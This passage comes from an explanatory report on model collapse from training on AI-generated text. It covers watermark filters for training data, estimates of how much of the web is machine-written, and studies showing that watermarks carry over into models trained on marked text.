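
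A model trained on a rival's output may therefore answer more factual questions correctly than before but write with less variety. Its scores on knowledge tests would rise, and the loss of variety would be noticed only if someone measured it.

### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers already train models on synthetic data, though the dispute continues. Microsoft has trained its Phi models on synthetic textbooks since 2023, and it also used synthetic data to fill gaps in later models' mathematics. Nvidia offers NeMo Data Designer, a framework for making synthetic training data (*NeMo Data Designer*, 2026). Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* states that developers increasingly train their most advanced models on synthetic data, and meanwhile models have kept improving.

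It's hard to say how much training data is synthetic. Vu and colleagues note that most companies stopped describing their data in any detail after 2023. But what companies have published is consistent with data accumulating from one model version to the next. OpenAI's early GPT models reused parts of the same web and book collections, and the Phi models reused collections of code and programming questions.

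Synthetic data work here because the developer adds information that the loop lacks. If the teacher is a better model than the student, its text contains knowledge that the student doesn't have. The developer can also order 10 million worked problems in a branch of mathematics that the web covers badly, and it can throw out bad examples, such as programs that fail their tests. In the height example, throwing out bad examples is like having someone with a tape measure discard the artificial measurements that are furthest off. That person adds information, so the argument that the points contain no new information no longer holds.

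The progress of recent models is strong evidence against the prediction that they would become useless, but weaker evidence about the effect of training on web text that nobody has selected. A company can compare its new model with last year's, but it can't easily compare it with the one it would have had if people had written all the web pages since 2022. More computing power and better methods could outweigh any harm from model-written text, so the model would still improve, but by less. Experiments that make this kind of comparison mostly find that synthetic data does some harm. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, trained language models from scratch with different proportions of synthetic text, and the models got worse as the proportion rose.

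### Rare facts, styles and languages

The harm from training on machine-written text depends on its share of the training data, whether the developer keeps its human data, and whether anyone chose which machine-written text to include. All of these can vary within one data set, so a model can lose rare subjects even when its performance on common ones doesn't suffer.

The synthetic share of web text can be much higher in a language with few speakers than across the whole web. If people have written 10,000 web pages in such a language and site owners add 90,000 that a model translated from English, the share in that language is 90 per cent, while across the whole web it might be 10 per cent. If Dohmatob and colleagues' formula held for each language separately, and the quality of the synthetic text were the same, the error that more data can't remove would be 81 times as large in this language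 as in the web as a whole, because it grows with the square of the share. This figure is only an illustration, because real languages aren't separate regressions and models carry over much of what they learn in one language to another. But the quality of the synthetic text would probably be lower too, since models write worst in the languages they have seen least.

The same technique can help such a language when used carefully. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, a commentary that plays down the risk of collapse, notes that synthetic text is valuable for building translation systems for small populations, where little human text exists. Kazdan and colleagues likewise found that synthetic examples help when real ones are scarce. The helpful amount in their test was about 1,000 examples, though, and the website owners in the example have no reason to stop there.

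According to *SynthSentry* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on model output can stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate, and theoretical work suggests that rare material disappears entirely instead of fading evenly. A reader would notice a model that answers with lists of jackrabbits, but would find it much harder to notice one that writes smoothly about a region's history and leaves out half its villages or replaces them with a made-up one.

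Selecting good training data is also hardest for rare facts. Developers can run a program or check a proof automatically, but they need an independent source to check a page about a village's history, and a rare fact may have only one source. A filter that favors typical language could make things worse, because it would remove dialect and odd personal styles along with the bad text. The safest material for rare facts is human writing, so it helps to know which pages people wrote.

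## Filtering training data by watermark

Google ran into this problem when it trained its translation system on pairs of web pages with the same content in two languages, because free translation tools had produced many of those pairs. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) searched the pages' source code for translation plug-ins and reported the results in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*. Pages that used a plug-in made up 50.6 per cent of the paired text in English and Tagalog, 44.5 per cent in English and Hindi, and 41.9 per cent in English and Galician. A system trained on such pairs would relearn its own earlier mistakes, so the researchers wanted to recognise Google's translations and leave them out.

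The translation system produced 100 possible translations of each sentence, and several were usually about equally good. The software ran the candidates through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking string of bits, and chose a good candidate whose hash had an unusually large share of 1s. To test a document, the detector hashed its sentences and counted the 1s. The hashes of a marked document contain clearly more 1s than the roughly 50% expected in an unmarked one.

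Changing one word altered all of a sentence's bits, so the researchers also tried hashing every run of three to five words, so that a change affects only the runs that contain it. Hashing single words didn't work because common words recur so often that their fixed bits push ordinary documents over the threshold. Dao and colleagues later found the same fault in watermarks with a one-token window.

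For French, the detector found 85 per cent of the marked text when it hashed whole sentences and 77 per cent when it hashed runs of words. The translations lost 0.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The researchers set the test to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked text, but the actual rate ranged from 1.8 to 7.5 per cent across four languages. They didn't train a new system on filtered text, so they couldn't say whether filtering would improve its translations.

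The European Commission's guidelines now exempt translation from the duty to mark AI output, so the law doesn't cover the use for which Google's researchers designed their watermark.

### The steps of a filter

A filter built today would start by downloading web pages and removing menus and advertisements. It would then split long pages into passages of a few hundred tokens, so that a watermarked paragraph isn't hidden by the unmarked text around it.

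The detector then tests each passage against each key it has. It must divide the text into tokens exactly as the marked model did, so the test should come before any cleaning that changes spelling or punctuation. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, point out that a company that replaces its key must keep testing for the old one, because text marked with it stays in circulation.

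Phan and colleagues suggest combining watermark evidence across a collection of texts, because evidence too weak to judge one text can be strong when pooled. Suppose that each short page on a website scores one standard deviation above chance, which proves nothing about any single page. If the pages are independent, 25 of them together score five standard deviations above chance, and a developer could treat the whole site as machine-written. However, the site may also have a few pages that a person wrote, and these would be mislabeled.

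After the test, the simplest option is to remove the flagged passages. The developer could also keep them at a lower weight, so that they appear less often in training, or put a label in front of each one, so that the model can learn its facts and associate its style with the label.

### How much of the web machines have written

The value of a filter depends on how much machine-written text there is to remove. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, in 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran style-based detectors on the pages. They used the snapshots from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and texts of known origin to measure how much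 machine writing the detectors miss.

By August 2026, about 24 per cent of the pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It varied a good deal across the web:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
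| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| The few hundred most linked-to sites | 11.6% |
| The least linked-to sites | 27.5% |

A developer who draws more heavily on universities, government bodies and well-known sites gets less AI text without running a detector. But much of the rare material is on small sites, such as those of local organisations and family businesses.

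Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive and found a lower share, with signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages in 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector, Open Pangram, and a second one. Unlike Pew, they also counted edited text and corrected for the pages that detectors miss, though it isn't clear that these differences account for a threefold gap.

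The share is higher among recent pages. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 snapshot, more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, and Pew found such dates on 10 to 15 per cent of pages.

### What the filter leaves behind

Let s be the synthetic share of the pages before filtering, c the coverage, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The filter removes a synthetic page only if someone marked it and the detector finds the mark, so a fraction 1 − cd of the synthetic pages remains. It keeps a fraction 1 − f of the human pages. The synthetic share of what is left is

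s(1 − cd) / [s(1 − cd) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 40 per cent of the pages are synthetic, half of the synthetic pages are watermarked, and the detector finds 60 per cent of the watermarks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages. Of every 1,000 pages, the filter removes 120 of the 400 synthetic pages and 6 of the 600 human pages. That leaves 874 pages, of which 280, or 32 per cent, are synthetic.

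If coverage and detection were both about 95 per cent (cd = 0.9), the filter would remove 360 of the 400 synthetic pages, and the synthetic share would fall to 6 per cent. The next table repeats this calculation for several starting shares. The values of c, d and f are illustrative, and nobody has measured coverage across the web. The synthetic share of English-language pages would reach the 40 per cent in the last row around April 2027 if it kept growing at its recent rate of 10.8 percentage points a year.

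| Pages | Synthetic share before | After, if cd = 0.3 | After, if cd = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com pages, by Pew's estimate | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| All pages, August 2026 | 24% | 18% | 3% |
| English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| Illustration | 40% | 32% | 6% |

Improving only watermark coverage or only detection doesn't achieve much. If 40 per cent of the data is AI-generated, filtering with a perfect detector still leaves 25 per cent when only half of the AI content is watermarked. With full coverage and a detection rate of 60 per cent, it leaves 21 per cent.

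Coverage of the stored web is far below one half, because most AI text in the archives predates the watermarks. Suppose the AI share of all pages grows by another 8 points, to 32 per cent, by August 2027, and half of the added pages have marks. Coverage would then be 4 out of 32 points, or 12.5 per cent. With a detection rate of 60 per cent, the filter would reduce the synthetic share from 32 to about 30.5 per cent. This estimate leaves out Gemini's earlier marks and assumes that no old AI pages disappear, so the true result might be somewhat better. The filter would do much more on a collection of pages that first appeared after marking began.

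### What the reduction is worth

In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the part of the error that more data can't remove grows with the square of the synthetic share. Cutting the share from 40 to 32 per cent reduces that part by about a third, and cutting it to 6 per cent makes it about 40 times smaller. But the rest of the error falls as data are added, so it rises when the filter removes data, by 14 per cent in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. For a collection as large as the English web, the rest of the error is probably small already, so filtering is worthwhile. For a language with few pages, losing data may increase the error more than the cleaner mixture reduces it.

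Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, worked out the value of a detector more generally. They studied a model that learns how often each item in a fixed set appears, such as the villages mentioned in documents. In each round, a share α of the new data is real and the rest comes from the previous model.

If nobody can tell real documents from synthetic ones, a collection of n documents, a fraction α of them real, is worth roughly nα² real documents. With α at 1 per cent, a million documents include 10,000 real ones but are worth about 100. This is because, if a village is more common in reality than in the previous model's output, only the real documents reflect the difference. The collection as a whole therefore shifts by just 1 per cent of that difference, while the synthetic documents still add their full share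 of random variation. With perfect labels, the learner would get the value of all 10,000 real documents.

A watermark detector gives a result somewhere in between. It multiplies nα² by

(1 − f)² / u + f² / (1 − u)

where u is the share of all documents that the detector leaves unflagged. The table applies this to a million documents, with f at 1 per cent and unmarked synthetic pages counted as ones the detector missed. The results hold up to constant factors, and they assume that the learner knows α.

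| Real share | No labels | cd = 0.3 | cd = 0.9 | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360,000 | 404,000 | 557,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 13,400 | 51,900 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 139 | 900 | 10,000 |

When most documents are real, a filter that catches 90 per cent of the synthetic ones gives nearly the same benefit as perfect labels. When only 1 per cent are real, the same filter gives 9 per cent of that benefit, because the synthetic documents it misses still outnumber the real ones by about ten to one. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that as real data become scarcer, a watermark helps much only if the miss rate falls along with the share of real data. So a filter would be least effective where it is needed most, in languages and subjects where machine-written text is already widespread.

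### What the filter removes wrongly

In Visokay and colleagues' study, an average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to test. If 24 per cent of them contain AI text, a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate would delete about 12 million human-written pages. Ten detectors with independent errors would delete about 115 million. At the stricter threshold that Dao and colleagues propose, one detector would delete about 30,000.

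Losing 12 million pages would hardly matter if they were spread evenly over the web, but detectors' mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of text. In tests by Dao and colleagues, Google's trained SynthID detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of court opinions and a third of Python code. A filter that used it would remove a large part of the human-written law and software from the collection. It would also catch little AI-generated code, since most watermarks on code are too weak to detect.

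Mixed text is harder to deal with, because the detector can be right about the watermark and the page can still be worth keeping. Suppose a nurse writes a detailed account of how her town's clinic handled a flood and asks Claude to smooth the English. Claude chooses many of the words, so the page has a genuine watermark, but the facts come from the nurse and may appear nowhere else. A filter meant to preserve rare facts should keep the page, yet the detector's score depends only on the wording. People who write in a second language probably ask for this kind of help more often than others, so deleting watermarked text could remove more of what they know.

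The filter also removes good synthetic text. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is useful whether a person or a model wrote it, and developers pay to produce such text. They can exempt the synthetic data they pay for, since they know where it came from, but the filter would still remove a good watermarked explanation found on someone else's website.

Down-weighting flagged pages reduces all these losses. In the example of 1,000 pages, 126 are flagged, 120 of them synthetic. The developer could train on flagged pages one-tenth as often as on the others, so the 6 human pages and pages like the nurse's would still contribute a little.

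### A company's own output and its rivals'

As Srinivasan noted, developers can build detectors only for their own marks, so a developer needs its rivals' help to find any output but its own. For images, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) propose in *BitMark for Infinity* that a generator's owner keep the detector private and use it only to exclude the generator's images from later training.

The developer has a second clue that text came from its own model. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model gives higher probabilities to text it generated than to text it hasn't seen, even without a watermark. This works less well for text from a rival's model, which has different patterns.

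Suppose a developer's models wrote 30 per cent of the synthetic pages, all of them watermarked, and its detector finds 60 per cent of the marks. Removing only the developer's own output would then reduce a synthetic share of 40 per cent to about 35 per cent. This might help more than the small reduction suggests, because a model's own output repeats what it already knows, including its errors, while a rival's text can add knowledge. Vu and colleagues found that training on a rival's text also makes the models more alike.

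Companies could agree to check each other's training data for watermarks. Each company could run its own detector on passages the others send and return the scores without giving away its key. But each would learn something about what its rivals train on, which they may not want to reveal. Developers who start from the same public archive could avoid this by having every company score the archive once and publish the results, though the published scores would also help anyone trying to remove or forge a watermark.

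### What researchers have tested

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that removed watermarked text or images from the training data of several successive models and measured the effect on quality. The evidence for watermark filtering comes from theory and from experiments that identified synthetic data in other ways.

*Language Generation with Replay* (2026) gives theoretical reasons why watermarking and data cleaning can prevent collapse. It assumes that a model's earlier outputs return to the training data word for word, but notes that people paraphrase and edit them in practice. *Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, studies how watermarks in images fade over repeated rounds of training and generation, which affects whether a filter could still detect them.

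Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran the closest experiment on text, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They used two small language models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They cut Wikipedia articles into blocks of 512 tokens, gave a model the first half of each block and had it write the second half. Each new generation started from the same pretrained model and trained on data that included the previous generation's text. They continued to generation 9.

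Before testing any filter, the researchers compared ways of picking the next token, with each generation training only on synthetic text. SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13 to 90 when it always picked the most probable token, but only from 13.4 to 14.8 when it sampled tokens according to its own probabilities. With the same sampling, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59.

In the main test, the data were half human and half synthetic, with no labels to distinguish them during training. The researchers trained a style-based detector on texts from 27 language models. It was right 86 per cent of the time on kinds of writing and text by GPT-4 that were not in its training data. They used its estimates as weights, so that texts it classified as human were more likely to enter the training set and could enter it up to ten times.

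They compared this method with training on everything and with a perfect filter that removed all the synthetic text. Training on everything made the models worse over the generations, while weighted sampling prevented the decline. By generation 9, GPT-2's perplexity under its worst sampling method was 26 per cent lower with the weighting than without it. For SmolLM2 the gain was between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent.

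Weighted sampling also beat the perfect filter for both models. The researchers take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. Part of the gain may come from more training, because weighted sampling drew one and a half times as many examples as the whole pool held, while the perfect filter left only half the pool. Still, the result is a reason for caution in judging a watermark filter by how much synthetic text it removes. A style-based detector's mistakes are also helpful, because the synthetic text it misclassifies as human closely resembles human writing and is probably the best of the synthetic text. A watermark score has no such connection with quality, since a poor paragraph and an excellent one can have equally strong watermarks.

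The researchers fine-tuned small models on one dataset and did not train any from scratch, so nobody knows whether the advantage over a perfect filter would hold for a large model trained on trillions of tokens.

*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) describes an image filter that needs no watermark. The filter uses the compressed form in which an image model represents pictures. In an experiment over five generations, it removed recent synthetic pictures and kept more of the real ones, leaving a collection closer to the original photographs.

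### Other ways to protect the data

Watermarks compete with several methods that don't depend on anyone having marked anything.

| Method | What it relies on | Main weakness | Tested over several generations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark filter | Marks and access to keys | Unmarked, edited and translated text | No |
| Dated archive | The date of a crawl | No knowledge of later events | Yes, as the human data that researchers kept |
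| Keeping earlier data | Storage and computing power | New data still arrive unsorted | Yes |
| Style-based detector | Habits typical of AI writing | Models that write as people do | Yes, with small models |
| Verifier | A check on content | Claims that nobody can check | Yes, with small models |

Dated archives are the simplest way to avoid AI-generated text. Common Crawl has saved scans of the web since 2008, and a page in its 2021 archive existed in 2021, whatever date the page now shows. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-generated text was close to zero before 2022. Developers can use archives from before then without a detector, so they don't lose human text to false positives. However, a model trained only on those archives would know nothing about later events.

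The old archives also contain a larger share of machine-written text in small languages than in English. Half of the paired English and Tagalog text that Google mined in 2011 came from translation plug-ins, though Venugopal and colleagues caution that the share among all Tagalog pages may have been different. A developer who assumes that people wrote everything before 2022 will take in some early machine translation, which was much worse than today's.

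Keeping earlier data stops the error from growing without limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists it among the standard remedies, along with a high share of real data. But Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove in *From Collapse to Improvement* that even if a developer keeps everything, later models can't do better than a well-chosen first model without new real data. If the share of new real data stays above some minimum and the collections keep growing, the error falls towards zero even without filtering out the synthetic data. This suggests that a developer with plenty of new human writing may not need a filter, and that finding such writing is more important than removing all the synthetic text.

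Bakshi and Chakraborty also derive the filter formula and use it to explain a limit on detectors that look only at the text. The distance between human writing and a model's writing runs from 0, if the two are identical, to 1, if they never overlap. A detector's false positive rate and miss rate must add up to at least 1 minus that distance. If the distance is 0.3 for passages of some length and the detector may wrongly flag 1 per cent of human passages, it can find at most 31 per cent of the machine-written ones. Style-based detection therefore gets harder as models write more like humans.

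The limit doesn't apply to watermarks, because a detector with a key has information beyond the text itself. This matters even for AI text that nobody can distinguish from human writing, because such text isn't entirely safe to train on. As the village example from the study of collapse shows, even an ideal model loses rare things when it writes a finite number of documents, and no detector could find the loss in any one of them. A watermark could still identify these documents as AI output, which gives it an advantage over style-based detectors on text that is harmful only in bulk.

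Another option is to change how the model learns. Models are most confident about their own text, so Shabgahi and colleagues developed a training method that skips any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. They tested it on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages, as the share of real data fell from 100 to about 15 per cent. The models could take in 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. The method needs no watermark key and works whether or not the AI text is watermarked.

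### Judging correctness instead of origin

Unlike these methods, verifiers select data by whether it is correct or useful. A program that passes its tests stays in the training set, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and others trained models entirely on synthetic samples they had selected. According to Drayson and colleagues, these models did about as well as ones trained on the original human data.

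The verifier brings in information from outside the loop, along with its own errors. Theoretical work on linear regression predicts that repeated training under a verifier improves a model at first and then pulls it towards the verifier's own estimates. If a person threw out the artificial heights that were furthest off, using a tape measure that read one centimetre too long, the models would improve until they were also about one centimetre off, and further rounds wouldn't help. Experiments with small image and language models also showed early gains that levelled off or reversed.

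*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematical reasoning. A model trained on the same amount of its own selected answers each round improved at first and later got worse, even though a separate model had judged the answers. Increasing the amount each round worked better, though some of those models also declined after very long training.

For code and mathematics, a verifier is better than a watermark filter because it keeps good synthetic solutions and also catches bad human ones. Rare facts are hard to verify, so who wrote a page is one of the few clues to whether it is reliable.

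### Where a watermark adds something

Watermarks could improve the other methods even if they found only a small part of the AI text. Style-based detectors need examples of AI text as people publish it, but researchers mostly test them on texts they generated themselves. Pages with a strong watermark would supply real examples. If a style-based detector flagged 700 of 1,000 such pages, its detection rate would be about 70 per cent, and researchers could use this to correct their estimate of the AI share of the whole web. The corrected share would probably still be somewhat too low. Lightly edited pages are both more likely to keep their watermarks and easier to recognise by style, so the detector would miss more than 30 per cent of the other AI pages.

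Watermarks would also help a developer judge how much independent evidence it has for a claim. If 500 pages give the same date for a battle, a model trained on them will learn the date with confidence. If 450 of those pages have the same company's watermark, they may all repeat one model's mistake, and the developer could count them as a single source. Some of the other 50 may also be AI output, because an unmarked page may come from an open model or an older one. But the developer could start with these pages and check whether the date also appears in an archive from before 2022.

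## What a model inherits from watermarked training data

Marked text that a filter misses goes into the next model's training data, and that model can learn the mark. Its output then scores above chance on the first model's detector, even though nobody added a mark to it. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. Sablayrolles and others introduced the term in 2020 for images, when they showed that faint marks on as little as 1 per cent of a training set left a trace in the finished model.

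### How the mark gets into a second model

Suppose the key for a green-list watermark favours "overcast" over "grey" after "cold and", so the marked model writes "overcast" 88 times out of 100 instead of 50. A second model trained on that text has neither the key nor the watermarking software, but it learns which words usually follow "cold and", so it also writes "overcast" more often. Each time it does so after "cold and", the first model's detector counts a green token.

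A model can inherit a non-distorting watermark in the same way, because a company uses one key, and that key gives the same word an advantage whenever the same few tokens come before it.

The second model has to learn each preference separately, because the preferences look random without the key. The favoured word after "cold and" doesn't help predict the favoured word after "wet and". So the model learns the mark only for windows of preceding tokens that recur in its training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 windows of one token, 2.5 billion of two, and about 6 billion billion of four. Most four-token windows never occur in any training set, so the model can learn much less of a mark that uses a long window.

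Unmarked text dilutes the preference. In the earlier illustration for August 2027, about 4 per cent of web pages carried a mark. Even if one company had made all the marked pages, "overcast" would appear in about 51.5 per cent of the cases in a model's training data, instead of 50. If every token were such a choice, a 200-token passage by that model would score less than half a standard deviation above chance, too little for a detector to flag. But 100,000 tokens would score nearly ten standard deviations above chance, so a test on a large sample of the model's output can find the mark even when a test on one passage can't.

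### The first study on language models

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had Meta's Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, using a green-list watermark with a two-token window. They mixed this text with unmarked text in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent and fine-tuned an older model, Llama 1, on each mixture.

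Running the ordinary detector on the new model's answers was too weak a test. A tester who has the model's weights can do better by feeding it marked text and counting how many of the tokens it predicts at each position are green. A tester who can only chat with the model scores its answers instead, counting only the windows that are common in the marked text. The results also depended on whether the tester had kept the marked text used in training.

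| What the tester has | Share of training text that was marked | Chance that an innocent model scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the training text | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Chat access and the training text | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights only | 5% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Chat access only | 10% | Below 1 in 100,000 |

A company that suspects a rival is usually in the situation described in the last row, where the test needed on the order of 10,000 answers.

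The calculation behind these figures can easily produce false positives. In a first version, models that had never seen marked text also scored below 10⁻³⁰, because they repeated marked phrases from the tester's prompts. Sander and colleagues fixed this by skipping windows that appear in the prompt and ignoring repeats. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how a model that was never trained on marked text can still predict green tokens more often than chance if its language resembles the marked model's, because of how the marked text was selected.

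Training for longer or at a higher learning rate strengthened the watermark's trace. When a model trained on data that was 10 per cent watermarked was trained again on human conversations, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence of the watermark. The trace also carried over less well to some languages than others. After training on watermarked English text, the weakest result in another language had a p-value of about 0.008.

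### Distilled models

Companies have a commercial reason to care whether models inherit watermarks from their training data, because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which the terms of use usually forbid.

In the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 5,000 mathematics problems with its working shown, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on the 2,000 or so good solutions. They repeated this with the Gumbel method, TextSeal and SynthID-Text, all with three-token windows, and the student inherited the watermark each time. For TextSeal, a model that hadn't trained on watermarked text would have a chance of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of scoring as high. The test used the same solutions the student had trained on, so this is close to the best case for detection. All the students improved at school mathematics, by 11 to 15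 percentage points, and those trained on watermarked solutions did about as well as one trained on unmarked solutions, so a model can inherit a watermark without any sign of collapse.

Five months later, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Watermark Basins* how often a tester would succeed with chat access alone. They distilled the same 14-billion-parameter model into 24 kinds of student, 50 of each for every window length, and compared the older test with a new one at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

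| Window | Students detected by the older test | Students detected by the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 29% | 79% |
| 2 tokens | 12% | 66% |
| 3 tokens | 1.3% | 45% |

The new test compares how sets of answers would change a model's parameters, rather than counting tokens. The tester has the original model answer the same prompts under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it had never used. For each set of answers, and for the suspect's answers, software calculates the direction in which training on them would move the parameters of a small reference model. It then subtracts the directions that unrelated models share, such as those for mathematics in general. An innocent model would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing closer to the real key's direction than to any of the 999 decoys'. When none of the training text was marked, the test flagged none of 50 students.

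This also shows that the trace is specific to one key. A company that changed its key every year could tell roughly when a rival had collected its answers. But a student model trained on answers from many keys would learn little of the watermark, because the keys' preferences cancel out.

Chang and colleagues found that the new test, with a three-token window and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training text was watermarked. It caught more than 90 per cent of students once the share reached 75 per cent. It also worked only on the subject that the student had copied, and did not flag students distilled on mathematics when the tester asked them about code or chatted with them.

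Further training can hide the trace in a model's output without removing it from the weights. After the researchers trained the students on unmarked reasoning text from other subjects, the new test detected the trace in about 1 per cent of them, while a test on the weights still detected it in 95 per cent. The trace remained detectable in the output after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. It also remained detectable after compression, unless the compression was severe enough to ruin the model.

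A student model may not need to see the other model's text to inherit a mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass through the scores an evaluator model gives to a student's answers. The student picks up particular answer forms and ways of solving problems, so this mark differs from those in chatbots' wording.

### Which marks show up in single passages

Someone who finds a text on the web usually has only that passage to test and can't query the model that wrote it. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 640,000 watermarked samples from the same model, about 160 million tokens. They then ran the ordinary detector on 200-token passages that the trained model wrote without watermarking software. The table gives the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the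 median passage, which is 0.5 for a model without a watermark.

| Mark | Passages by the marked model | Passages by the model trained on its text |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token window | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, two-token window | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel, two-token window | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel, three-token window | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel, four-token window | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

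With a three-token Gumbel window, a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag more than half of the student's passages, but with a four-token window they look nearly unmarked. More training on watermarked text would narrow the gap, since the marks kept getting stronger as the researchers added data, with no sign of levelling off. Further training on ordinary text removed the marks.

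According to Raschka, Claude's watermark uses a four-token window, and SynthID-Text shifts each token choice less than the Gumbel method does. Single passages by a model trained on Claude's output should therefore rarely carry a detectable watermark. None of these studies tested OpenAI's textGrain. The second mark in Feng and colleagues' tamper-detection design depends on all the preceding text. A model trained on the marked text should learn almost nothing of this mark, because two long texts seldom begin in exactly the same way.

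*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (Liu, Cong et al., 2025) reports a similar loss with a green list. The detection score fell from about 20 in the marked text to about 6 in the output of the model trained on it, against a threshold of 4. The paper calls this a weak watermark and proposes sturdier ones, such as favouring a short fixed list of words, which a model can learn far more easily.

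### Images

According to earlier research that Kerner and colleagues cite, watermarks for diffusion models, such as Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, don't pass on to new models trained on the marked images. A new model first compresses the images and then learns from noisy versions of them, and the watermark seems to get lost in the process.

The BitMark watermark of Kerner and colleagues carries over to models fine-tuned on marked pictures. It works with Infinity, an image model that builds a picture from a long string of bits, and nudges the model towards bit patterns on a green list. About half the patterns in an ordinary picture are green, against 57.6 per cent in a marked one. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 marked pictures. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector then found the mark in 99.7 per cent of pictures by a second copy of Infinity and 98.9 per cent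 of pictures by Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model. They used fine-tuning as a stand-in for training from scratch, which was too expensive. All the training pictures were marked, so the result doesn't show what happens when marked pictures are a small minority.

Kerner and colleagues present BitMark as a defence against model collapse. They argue that if someone else trains a model on Infinity's pictures and posts its output, Infinity's owner can recognise that output as well and leave it out of future training data. Their main experiments test whether the detector can find the mark after one round of training. These experiments don't compare a series of models trained with and without this filtering, so they don't show that it prevents collapse.

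### Training from scratch

All the experiments described so far start from a finished model and train it further on a small, concentrated set of marked text. However, models learn from web pages during pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens.

The closest experiment is much smaller. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, about 1,500 times fewer than Meta used for Llama 3. To catch models that had seen test questions in advance, they had a model reword the questions of three standard tests with a green-list watermark, using a different key for each test, and added the reworded questions to the training data several times. When this raised a model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 5 percentage points, the model showed a trace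 of the watermark so strong that a model that hadn't seen the questions would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it. Such models showed no trace in the experiment.

The conditions suited the test because the researchers knew the exact text, repeated it and could read the model's predictions. The method can still fail. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports results for this one with a moderate mark and four repetitions. Models not trained on the marked text would score at least as high 61 per cent of the time on one test and 13 per cent of the time on another.

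Researchers don't appear to have published a test on a model pretrained at commercial scale with marked text mixed into its data. The result is hard to predict because human text would dilute the mark, as in the "overcast" example, but common windows would also recur many times in trillions of tokens, giving the model more chances to learn a small preference.

### Finding out afterwards

A developer that still has its training data gains little from testing the finished model for traces of a watermark, because it can run the detector on the data directly. The test is more useful when the data aren't available. Suppose a developer wants to use an open model to write synthetic data but doesn't know what that model was trained on. With the model's weights and its own watermark key, the developer can check whether the open model learned from watermarked text that the developer's models wrote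 earlier. If so, the synthetic data would probably repeat some of the mistakes in that text. The check can't keep the text out of the open model, which has already been trained, and it doesn't measure whether the text did any harm.

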